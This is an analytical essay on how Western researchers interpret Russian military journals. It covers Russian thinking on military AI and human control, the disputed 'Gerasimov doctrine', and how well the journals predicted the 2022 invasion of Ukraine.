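Burenok's 2021 article, which Fink reviewed for the NATO Defense College, is better evidence because readers can follow its argument. Burenok thought it would be easier to build AI into a weapon, which has a narrow job, than into the command of troops. Commanders work with incomplete information in situations that never repeat, so nobody can write algorithms to cover them all. For the time being, he wrote, automation could only prepare information for the commander's decision.

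Burenok listed five problems that Russia and everyone else still had to solve, including modelling how people reason in combat, getting machines to understand informal orders given in extreme danger, and training systems while they are in use. Fink judged that solving them would take a long time. Burenok ended by warning that a designer who lets any system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is taking a very risky path for all of humanity.

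The word "intellectualization" also needs care because it has referred to different technologies over time. Burenok meant machines that learn and adapt, but Edmonds and colleagues also quote a 2008 description in which it meant systems that human experts build and store in databases in advance, a much older kind of AI.

Thomas and CNA differ in a similar way on nuclear war. In *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry*, Thomas (2020) wrote that the only safeguard left was the minds of those in charge, at least "until robotics take over". He told the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 ignored a false warning of an American missile attack. CNA looked instead at Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. It is believed to be semi-automatic, with a human crew who check the sensors' reports against the authority they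 have been given. CNA took this as a sign that Moscow prefers to keep people involved. The design is reasonable evidence of what Soviet planners preferred, but weaker evidence of what their successors prefer.

Thomas found an article that someone following only the news would probably have missed, but he gave readers no idea whether it was typical. CNA described the range of views, though it drew much of that range from the same kind of journals, such as *Military Thought*, where both Zarudnitsky and Galkin were writing. CNA's word "prevalent" is also an impression, since its researchers did not count who held which view.

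### Did these researchers build on Thomas?

There is very little sign that CNA's analysts built on Thomas's work, although he had been explaining Russian military writing for decades before CNA started its newsletter. The reference list in Edmonds and colleagues runs to more than 20 pages and has no entry for Thomas. None of Fink's seven footnotes cites him. Puranen and Kukkola, in their comparison of Russian and Chinese writing, list ten earlier studies of the two countries' thinking on military AI, including Bendett's 2024 work but nothing by Thomas. Bendett has written a great deal and may cite Thomas somewhere, but one or two citations would not show that his approach came from Thomas.

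The dates also make it unlikely that Thomas influenced CNA's work on AI. His main pages on the subject appeared in January 2021, when CNA's year-long project was well under way. That May, CNA's announcement to defence readers called the resulting report, by Edmonds and colleagues, "the first major piece of U.S. research" on Russia's AI efforts. The claim was publicity, but the few pages Thomas had written on the subject hardly contradict it.

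This research overlaps with Thomas's work, and both use Maslennikov and Pashentsev. Edmonds and colleagues explain that the aim of disorganizing an enemy's forces began in writing on electronic warfare and then spread to other kinds of attack. Chatham House also stresses the disruption of enemy command and the initial period of war. But anyone who reads the Russian journals will find these ideas there without relying on Thomas.

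CNA's closest link to Thomas is through his old office, the Foreign Military Studies Office. CNA cites Lester Grau and Charles Bartles of that office on how Russian artillery uses drones, and reproduces a diagram that also appears in their work. Arguably, CNA and Thomas shared a method, reading what Russians publish in Russian, and CNA applied it to more kinds of material.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

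Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 let analysts test what Russian officials had been saying. In his first assessment, *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (2022), Bendett said that the war and the resulting sanctions had halted several AI efforts. The news site *Defense One* published the article, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also posted it.

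A year later, Bendett (2023) returned to the question of human control in *Russian military debates AI development and use*. He reported that the Defence Ministry saw AI as a tool for decision-making and for managing drones and robots, with a "human-in-the-loop" as its guiding approach. He drew on official speeches, including Putin's, and on the military's own debate, where the line about creative functions that were once a human prerogative reappeared. These sources were evidence of the ministry's stated aims.

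Bendett acknowledged in his longer paper, CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), that it was often difficult to tell whether the Defence Ministry had actually used AI-enabled weapons, including in Ukraine. According to Fox News, he argued that Russia's eagerness to catch up with the West could lead it to take greater risks, and he relied on public statements, announcements and Russian-language media. These sources are broader than Thomas's, but they still consist mostly of Russians' descriptions of their own plans.

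In December 2025, Puranen and Kukkola concentrated instead on the domestic debates in Russia and China. They wanted to compare the two countries' core ideas about how AI will change war, and journals are the right source for that. Few people had made this comparison using sources in the original languages.

The same month, the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) published a much more definite account of what Russia was using, *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025). It lists AI-enabled loitering munitions (drones that circle before striking), reconnaissance platforms, automated targeting tools and electronic warfare. The list doesn't show how well any of the weapons worked, but it makes Bendett's fears for the AI boom look too pessimistic about the battlefield. He was right that Russia would have trouble doing it alone, since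 the report also finds that Russia depended on foreign help, particularly Chinese components and Iranian drones.

Two 2026 studies by Kate Bondar at CSIS are more specific. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* examines official ambitions and battlefield practice, and finds that Russia no longer gives priority to building a single automated command system for all its forces and has moved towards separate software for particular tasks. In 2021, CNA had described the single system as a central ambition and compared it with an American project to connect the sensors of every service. Burenok had explained in a theoretical journal that spring why command would be the hard part.

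The CSIS study also covers Russia's data collection in 2025 and its reliance on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The data collection is relevant to a complaint from 2018, when Burenok and his colleagues argued that a lack of training data kept AI from producing inventive or risky solutions. Open-weight models can save years of work for a country with a small AI industry. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, from Hybrid CoE, a European research centre in Helsinki, finds that Russia also uses widely available AI tools in propaganda, to strengthen tactics it already had.

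Bondar's other study (2026) bears directly on the dispute over human control, because it concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to steer one, but they did find a computer powerful enough to run software that recognises objects and makes decisions. The missing parts alone would be weak evidence, since a missile can also fly to a fixed point without an operator, but together with the computer they make a good case that the drone can choose what to hit.

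Russia has kept modifying and deploying the V2U even though it has killed or injured civilians, so this was probably not a single unauthorised experiment. A person still decides when and where to launch it, and a Russian officer could perhaps call that setting the robot a task. But using the V2U is hard to reconcile with the human-in-the-loop approach the Defence Ministry described in 2023.

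## Whether theoretical journals reveal Russian doctrine

The usual objection to work like Thomas's is that articles in theoretical journals are a poor guide to what the Russian military will do. Officers argued both sides of the question of human control in the Russian journals, for example, and an analyst who had read nothing else could not have told which side the V2U would bear out. Ofer Fridman, Mark Galeotti and Michael Kofman have each argued part of this case without naming Thomas. Fridman's footnotes list other analysts, several of whom wrote for NATO's defence college or a national defence academy. All three critics object to the way Western analysts habitually read Russian military texts, so the fair question is how far Thomas read them the same way.

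### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

On 27 February 2013 a trade newspaper, the *Military-Industrial Courier*, printed a speech by Gerasimov asking the Academy of Military Science what modern war is. Hardly anyone outside Russia noticed. Robert Coalson of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty came across it in June 2014, after Russia had taken Crimea, and translated most of it. He wrote in HuffPost that the speech closely matched what he had watched Russia do in Ukraine.

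Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security, posted the translation on his blog that July. He wanted a snappy title and called it "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War". Automatic Ballpoint's blog post *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018) reprints his recollection that he had warned readers in the text itself that it was not a doctrine.

The phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" spread without Galeotti's warning about it. According to his article *The Gerasimov Doctrine* in *Berlin Policy Journal*, the *Financial Times* wrote about the general with a doctrine for Russia, and the phrase turned up in official Western military documents. Galeotti (2018) eventually retracted it, writing, "It doesn't exist." A doctrine in the Russian sense determines which weapons to buy and how many soldiers to recruit, which a speech asking scholars for ideas does not do.

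It also isn't clear whose ideas were in Gerasimov's speech. Galeotti doubts that Gerasimov wrote it. Fridman (2019), in *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"*, traces it to the earlier work of Chekinov and Bogdanov, but Thomas noticed that several trends in an article Chekinov and Bogdanov published in late 2013 seem to come almost word for word from the speech. Fridman and Thomas could both be right if everyone was drawing on the same stock of phrases. In that case, any one of these texts shows fairly well what senior officers were saying, but doesn't prove that they had decided anything.

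Fridman thinks Gerasimov was really talking to politicians and, following Charles Bartles, takes the choice of the *Courier* as a sign of this. By the end of the 2000s Russia's leaders increasingly believed they could win conflicts without the army, and Gerasimov wanted them to keep paying for it. In *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine*, Kofman also reads the article as partly a budget argument. But the same speech appeared in the Academy's journal, under a duller title and with several diagrams, and Gerasimov used it to ask the Academy for help, so he was probably addressing scholars as well as politicians.

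Fridman's complaint about an "echo chamber" concerns a later Gerasimov speech, from March 2019. *The New York Times* reported that Gerasimov was pitching information operations as a form of war, and another analyst announced a new version of the doctrine. Fridman pointed out that Gerasimov gave the information struggle one short paragraph. He thought readers should have noticed other points, such as the "strategy of limited actions" abroad that Gerasimov drew from Syria, the goal of 475,000 contract soldiers by the end of 2025, and the demand that industry build enough modern weapons in peacetime because it could not adjust production once a war started.

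Thomas summarises the same speech well in *Russia's Conduct of War*. He devotes a few lines to information and concentrates on limited actions and on "active defence", a strategy of neutralising threats before they develop.

The speeches still have value. Stefanovich (2019) wrote in *The Moscow Times* that a Gerasimov doctrine had never existed, but called Gerasimov's 2019 speech crucial for understanding how he and his team saw war. Kofman is more cautious, arguing that the armed forces plan for all sorts of unlikely contingencies and that what they debate or plan is not necessarily what the Kremlin intends.

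### A term that disappeared

Thomas had attacked a similar label before Galeotti's retraction. In *The Evolving Nature of Russia's Way of War*, published in the US Army's *Military Review*, Thomas (2017) went back to the three texts that Western analysts cited most: Gerasimov's 2013 speech, Chekinov and Bogdanov's article of late 2013, and a 2015 speech by Andrey Kartapolov, then head of the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate.

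Thomas objected to "new-generation warfare", which US military centres were studying as Russia's way of fighting. He found the phrase in Chekinov and Bogdanov's article and almost nowhere else, and called it a "one off". Gerasimov had not used it in any of his five annual speeches to the Academy. Chekinov and Bogdanov dropped it themselves, and in seven later articles used only "new-type warfare", the General Staff's term. Thomas also blamed analysts who had read only the newspaper version of Gerasimov's speech and so missed its real title and its diagrams.

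Thomas miscounted AI titles, so his claims about what Russian journals leave out deserve some suspicion. His claim that the older phrase "disappeared" is easier to believe, because five speeches are easy to check and Kofman independently gives "new-type warfare" as the military's term. "Disappeared" may be slightly too strong, though, since the Jamestown Foundation's *How to Evaluate the Modernized Russian Military's Performance in Ukraine*, a foreword written in the first weeks of the 2022 war, still describes Russian theorists as using the older phrase for a stage in weapons technology.

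The article is a good answer to anyone who groups Thomas with the people who spread the "Gerasimov doctrine", but it also exposes a problem in his method. He concluded that the three texts could represent Russian military thought "at the highest levels" because their authors were so prominent. Chekinov and Bogdanov were among those authors, yet the phrase that made their article famous in the West was not taken up, so prominence evidently wasn't enough. Thomas had actually shown that an idea counts for more when the General Staff repeats it year after year, which is a better test than the one he stated.

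Thomas also kept using labels. Several parts of *Russia's Conduct of War* are headed "Russia's New Way of War", and the phrase is also in the title of Thomas (2021), *Russias New Way of War 2020 Chekinov Bogdanov*. He had less excuse for this than Galeotti, who regretted his own label.

### Four to one

Gerasimov's 2013 speech also included a diagram that put nonmilitary measures ahead of military ones by four to one, a ratio Thomas used for years. In the introduction to *Russia's Conduct of War*, Thomas wrote that nonmilitary measures "will be conducted" at that ratio. Three pages later he wrote that they "are now being implemented". His 2017 article and his testimony to Congress both use the present tense.

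Gerasimov's text supports the reading that he was describing how wars are already fought. In Coalson's translation, the role of nonmilitary means "has grown", and in many cases they have been more effective than weapons. His examples are foreign conflicts: the Arab Spring, and Libya, where he mentions a no-fly zone, a naval blockade and private military contractors working with the armed opposition. Russian leaders regarded such uprisings as covert American campaigns. Researchers at Clingendael, a Dutch institute, also think Gerasimov was describing Western methods, and like Thomas, they accuse the West of mirror-imaging.

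The meaning of the ratio depends a good deal on the tense. A NATO planner can learn from it what the General Staff fears if it describes what Western states already do, or what kind of conflict Russian officers are preparing for if it is a forecast. But "will be conducted" can easily be read as a plan, and a planner who believed that Russia meant to do four-fifths of its fighting without the army might reasonably move money from tanks to counter-propaganda.

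Thomas doesn't explain what the ratio counts. A sanctions package and an armoured division are both "measures", and nobody can sensibly add them up.

Russian spending does not look like a plan that favours nonmilitary over military measures by four to one. By Kofman's count, from 2011 the military bought close to 500 tactical aircraft, more than 600 helicopters and 13 brigades' worth of Iskander missiles, and about half the defence budget went on weapons, modernisation and research. Other agencies run most of the nonmilitary work from their own budgets, so these figures can't establish the ratio for the Russian state as a whole, but they do show what the General Staff wanted for itself. Fridman quotes Gerasimov as saying in 2016 that the role of the armed forces "is not decreasing, but only growing", and armed force was also at the centre of the Russian debate, according to a CNA occasional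 paper.

Gerasimov's speech was also about Russia, though. He said that the information space offered wide possibilities for weakening an enemy and that Russia had to improve its own activities there. Kartapolov went further in 2015. He spent much of his speech accusing the United States of new-type warfare, which he described as 80 to 90 per cent propaganda and the rest violence. Then he said that Russia was making full use of the features of new-type warfare and developing "asymmetric" methods of its own.

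Thomas rightly found Kartapolov's statement contradictory, but it contains an admission that Gerasimov's ratio does not. That makes it the source to cite for the argument that Russia planned to fight this way. Gerasimov's diagram supports that argument only if the reader changes its tense.

Gerasimov's remarks on AI are just as easy to misread. In 2013 he predicted battlefields full of walking, crawling, jumping and flying robots, and said that a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might be possible in the near future. He immediately went on to ask how Russia should fight a robotic enemy and what sort of robots it needed. He was setting research questions and did not claim to have the answers, but his predictions sound like a Russian programme when quoted alone.

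### What the invasion of Ukraine tested

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Gerasimov Appeals for Military Science to Forge New Forms of Combat*, Gerasimov said in 2019 that practical military strategy was unimaginable without a scientific basis. Russia invaded Ukraine three years later, and the journals' forecasts did poorly.

Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote in 2013 that a future war would open with information, electronic and aerospace operations, along with precision weapons and long-range artillery. Ground troops would enter mainly at the end, to defeat the remaining forces. Slipchenko, the theorist of "noncontact" war, expected precision weapons and information to eventually win wars without a conventional ground force. In February 2022 Russia sent ground columns towards Kyiv at the start of the invasion, before it had destroyed Ukraine's air force, and the war became a long fight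 on land.

General Smolovyj, who heads a research centre at the General Staff's academy, anticipated part of this. Minic (2023), in *What Does the Russian Army Think About its War in Ukraine?*, quotes him writing in *Military Thought* in late 2021 that the land army was now the "epicentre" of armed struggle, despite the earlier predictions of noncontact war. Someone who kept up with the journals, as Thomas always urged, would have known that the theory was changing, but not what the invasion plan was.

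Two analysts disagree about where that plan came from. Dougherty (2022), in *Strange Debacle*, argues that Western estimates went wrong partly because they assumed Russia would follow its doctrine, which it mostly did not. No credible observer expected Russian commanders to send small, unsupported units into ambushes when they had battalion tactical groups, mixed units of about 800 troops with their own armour, artillery and air defence. The operation also had no overall commander.

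Minic, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, thinks theory strongly influenced Russia's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. For thirty years Russian theorists had written about "bypassing" armed struggle, meaning that a state wins mainly by indirect means and uses its army late and in a limited way. He says the planners expected something like the Soviet-led occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Troops got 24 hours' notice and knew little about what they were supposed to do beyond avoiding Ukrainian units.

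Dougherty is referring to the rules and exercises that show how Russian units normally attack, while Minic is referring to an idea about how states win. If both are right, the theorists were a better guide to the Kremlin's hopes in 2022 than doctrine was to the army's behaviour. That would weaken the case of critics who think only doctrine matters.

Minic's claim that theory led planners to expect a quick collapse is hard to prove. They could have expected one without reading any theory, because taking Crimea had been easy, because their own intelligence was bad, or because Ukrainian leaders had fled under pressure before. Minic himself partly blames flawed intelligence.

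### Which mistakes came from the journals?

Some American intelligence officials reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine war* (2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien call expert judgements of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality" and find the experts' certainty as remarkable as their error.

*Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz, 2023) defends the specialists. Renz argues that politicians and pundits who had ignored the Russian military until 2014 overcorrected after Crimea and portrayed Putin as a strategic genius. Specialists had warned against this. Dmitry Gorenburg, later one of CNA's authors, wrote in 2014 that Crimea revealed nothing about whether Russian forces could handle complex operations. Tor Bukkvoll, a Norwegian analyst, said in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become the greater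 danger. Renz also doubts that better analysis would have produced an accurate forecast, because morale and leadership are hard to measure and a war's outcome also depends on the opponent.

She is persuasive about the narratives, but a warning from 2014 or 2016 doesn't show what specialists believed in early 2022. Dougherty, who is sympathetic to the specialists, concedes that most of them expected Russia to win quickly.

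Very little of this error came from reading theoretical journals. O'Brien originally complained that analysts paid too much attention to weapons and doctrine. Reading theory did lead to a different mistake, the belief that subversion and information would largely replace ground combat, but Fridman, Kofman and CNA had all argued against it before the invasion.

The other failures need separate explanations:

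- **Logistics and command.** Analysts knew about the weaknesses. In a wargame several years earlier, Dara Massicot had named both as limits on what Russia could do against NATO. The mistake was to assume that Moscow knew its own limits and would plan around them.
- **Corruption.** Dougherty mentions falsified reports inside the Russian forces. An officer proposing a new way to fight has no reason to write about these, and he may not know about them.
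- **Political decisions.** In a *Kyiv Post* report that Low (2025) reposted, Roger McDermott argues that calling the war a "special military operation" was a political fiction that deprived the army of what it needed for a large war. No general made that choice in a journal article.
- **Ukraine.** Renz admits that Western scholars knew comparatively little about Ukrainian capabilities. Russian journals could hardly have corrected this, since Moscow got Ukraine wrong too.

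Fridman's own record is mixed. In 2019 he read Gerasimov as calling for a highly professional intervention force able to act worldwide, and he criticised McDermott for doubting that Russia could afford one. Fridman was right that the West should take Russian ambitions seriously, but he relied too heavily on the Kremlin's habit of keeping its promises. The army that advanced on Kyiv was poorly organised and badly equipped. Bendett's caution about announced AI weapons also applies here.

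### An idea that did become doctrine

The best counterexample to the critics is Burenok's research on using precision strikes to manage escalation, which he led more than a decade before his 2021 article on AI. Russians call the concept "strategic deterrence through the use of force", and Fink describes it as "now-doctrinal". Russia would make a limited strike on a military or economic target to show the other side the damage it would suffer by continuing, and could then strike harder if it had to.

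Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Kofman describes increasing levels of damage in Russian thinking, from single conventional strikes to massed precision weapons to nuclear weapons. He counts the use of limited force to manage escalation among the more important doctrinal developments after 2014. Gerasimov said in 2018 that new weapons would let Russia shift most strategic deterrence tasks from nuclear to non-nuclear forces, and the state armament programme for 2018–2027 emphasised precision weapons.

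Unlike most contributors to *Military Thought*, Burenok had worked close to the people who decided what weapons Russia would develop and buy. He had run the Defence Ministry's 46th institute, which studies those questions. The idea then appeared in the chief of staff's speeches and in procurement. An analyst could have traced this progression without secret documents, but would have needed sources beyond the journals.

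One success chosen in hindsight does not show how often journal proposals are adopted. Nobody seems to have taken, say, every proposal in *Military Thought* for 2010 and checked how many the armed forces had adopted ten years later. Without a count like that, Burenok's deterrence research and the vanished "new-generation warfare" are just two anecdotes that support opposite conclusions. If Burenok's ideas about AI take as long to reach doctrine as his deterrence research did, they will not get there until the 2030s, when the technology he was writing about will be long out of date.

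### Reading the journals in wartime

The war has made such checks harder. On 4 March 2022 Russia passed a law against spreading "fake news", with prison sentences of up to 15 years, and older laws already punished people for discussing current military operations. The Jamestown Foundation foreword describes Russian analysts, bloggers and social media as unusually quiet in the first weeks. Most information came from sources friendly to Ukraine, and nobody could tell whether a video of a broken-down convoy showed a general problem or an isolated failure.

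After Russia's five-day war with Georgia in 2008, a Moscow think tank with close ties to the government published a frank account of the Russian army's failings, but it took two years to appear.

*Military Thought* was more open than the Russian media. Minic read all sixteen issues from March 2022 to June 2023, about a hundred articles on military science, and found plenty of criticism. In December 2022 Smolovyj complained that Russia had no method for assessing what its troops could do in combat, which he called a "serious problem". Two other officers wrote that moving troops up to the border had not been enough to deter anyone, and pointed to Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

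The authors often criticised the leadership only indirectly, and they all blamed the West for the war. The journals can still show what Russian officers think went wrong with their drones, artillery or planning, but they are a poor source of evidence on whether those officers doubt that Russia should have invaded.

Some of the proposals are also doubtful. Colonel Gnilomëdov, a consultant to Gerasimov, wrote in 2023 that forecasters' subjective opinions had led to errors. Theorists recommended more automation to prevent them, although the National Defence Management Centre had owned a supercomputer for forecasting conflicts since 2014. Minic sees in this an unrealistic faith that technology can remove chance from human affairs. He is probably right, and Russian enthusiasm for AI forecasting is not good evidence that it works.

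Theoretical journals are hardest to interpret when a topic or a writer disappears from them. Thomas admitted in 2017 that he did not know whether "new-generation warfare" had lost its usefulness or moved into classified discussion. Chekinov and Bogdanov themselves published 13 articles in *Military Thought* between 2010 and 2017 and, according to Thomas in 2021, published nothing more in public after that. A count of titles like the one he made for AI would be even less informative today, because an officer who stops writing about a weapon may have lost interest in it or gone to work on it in secret.
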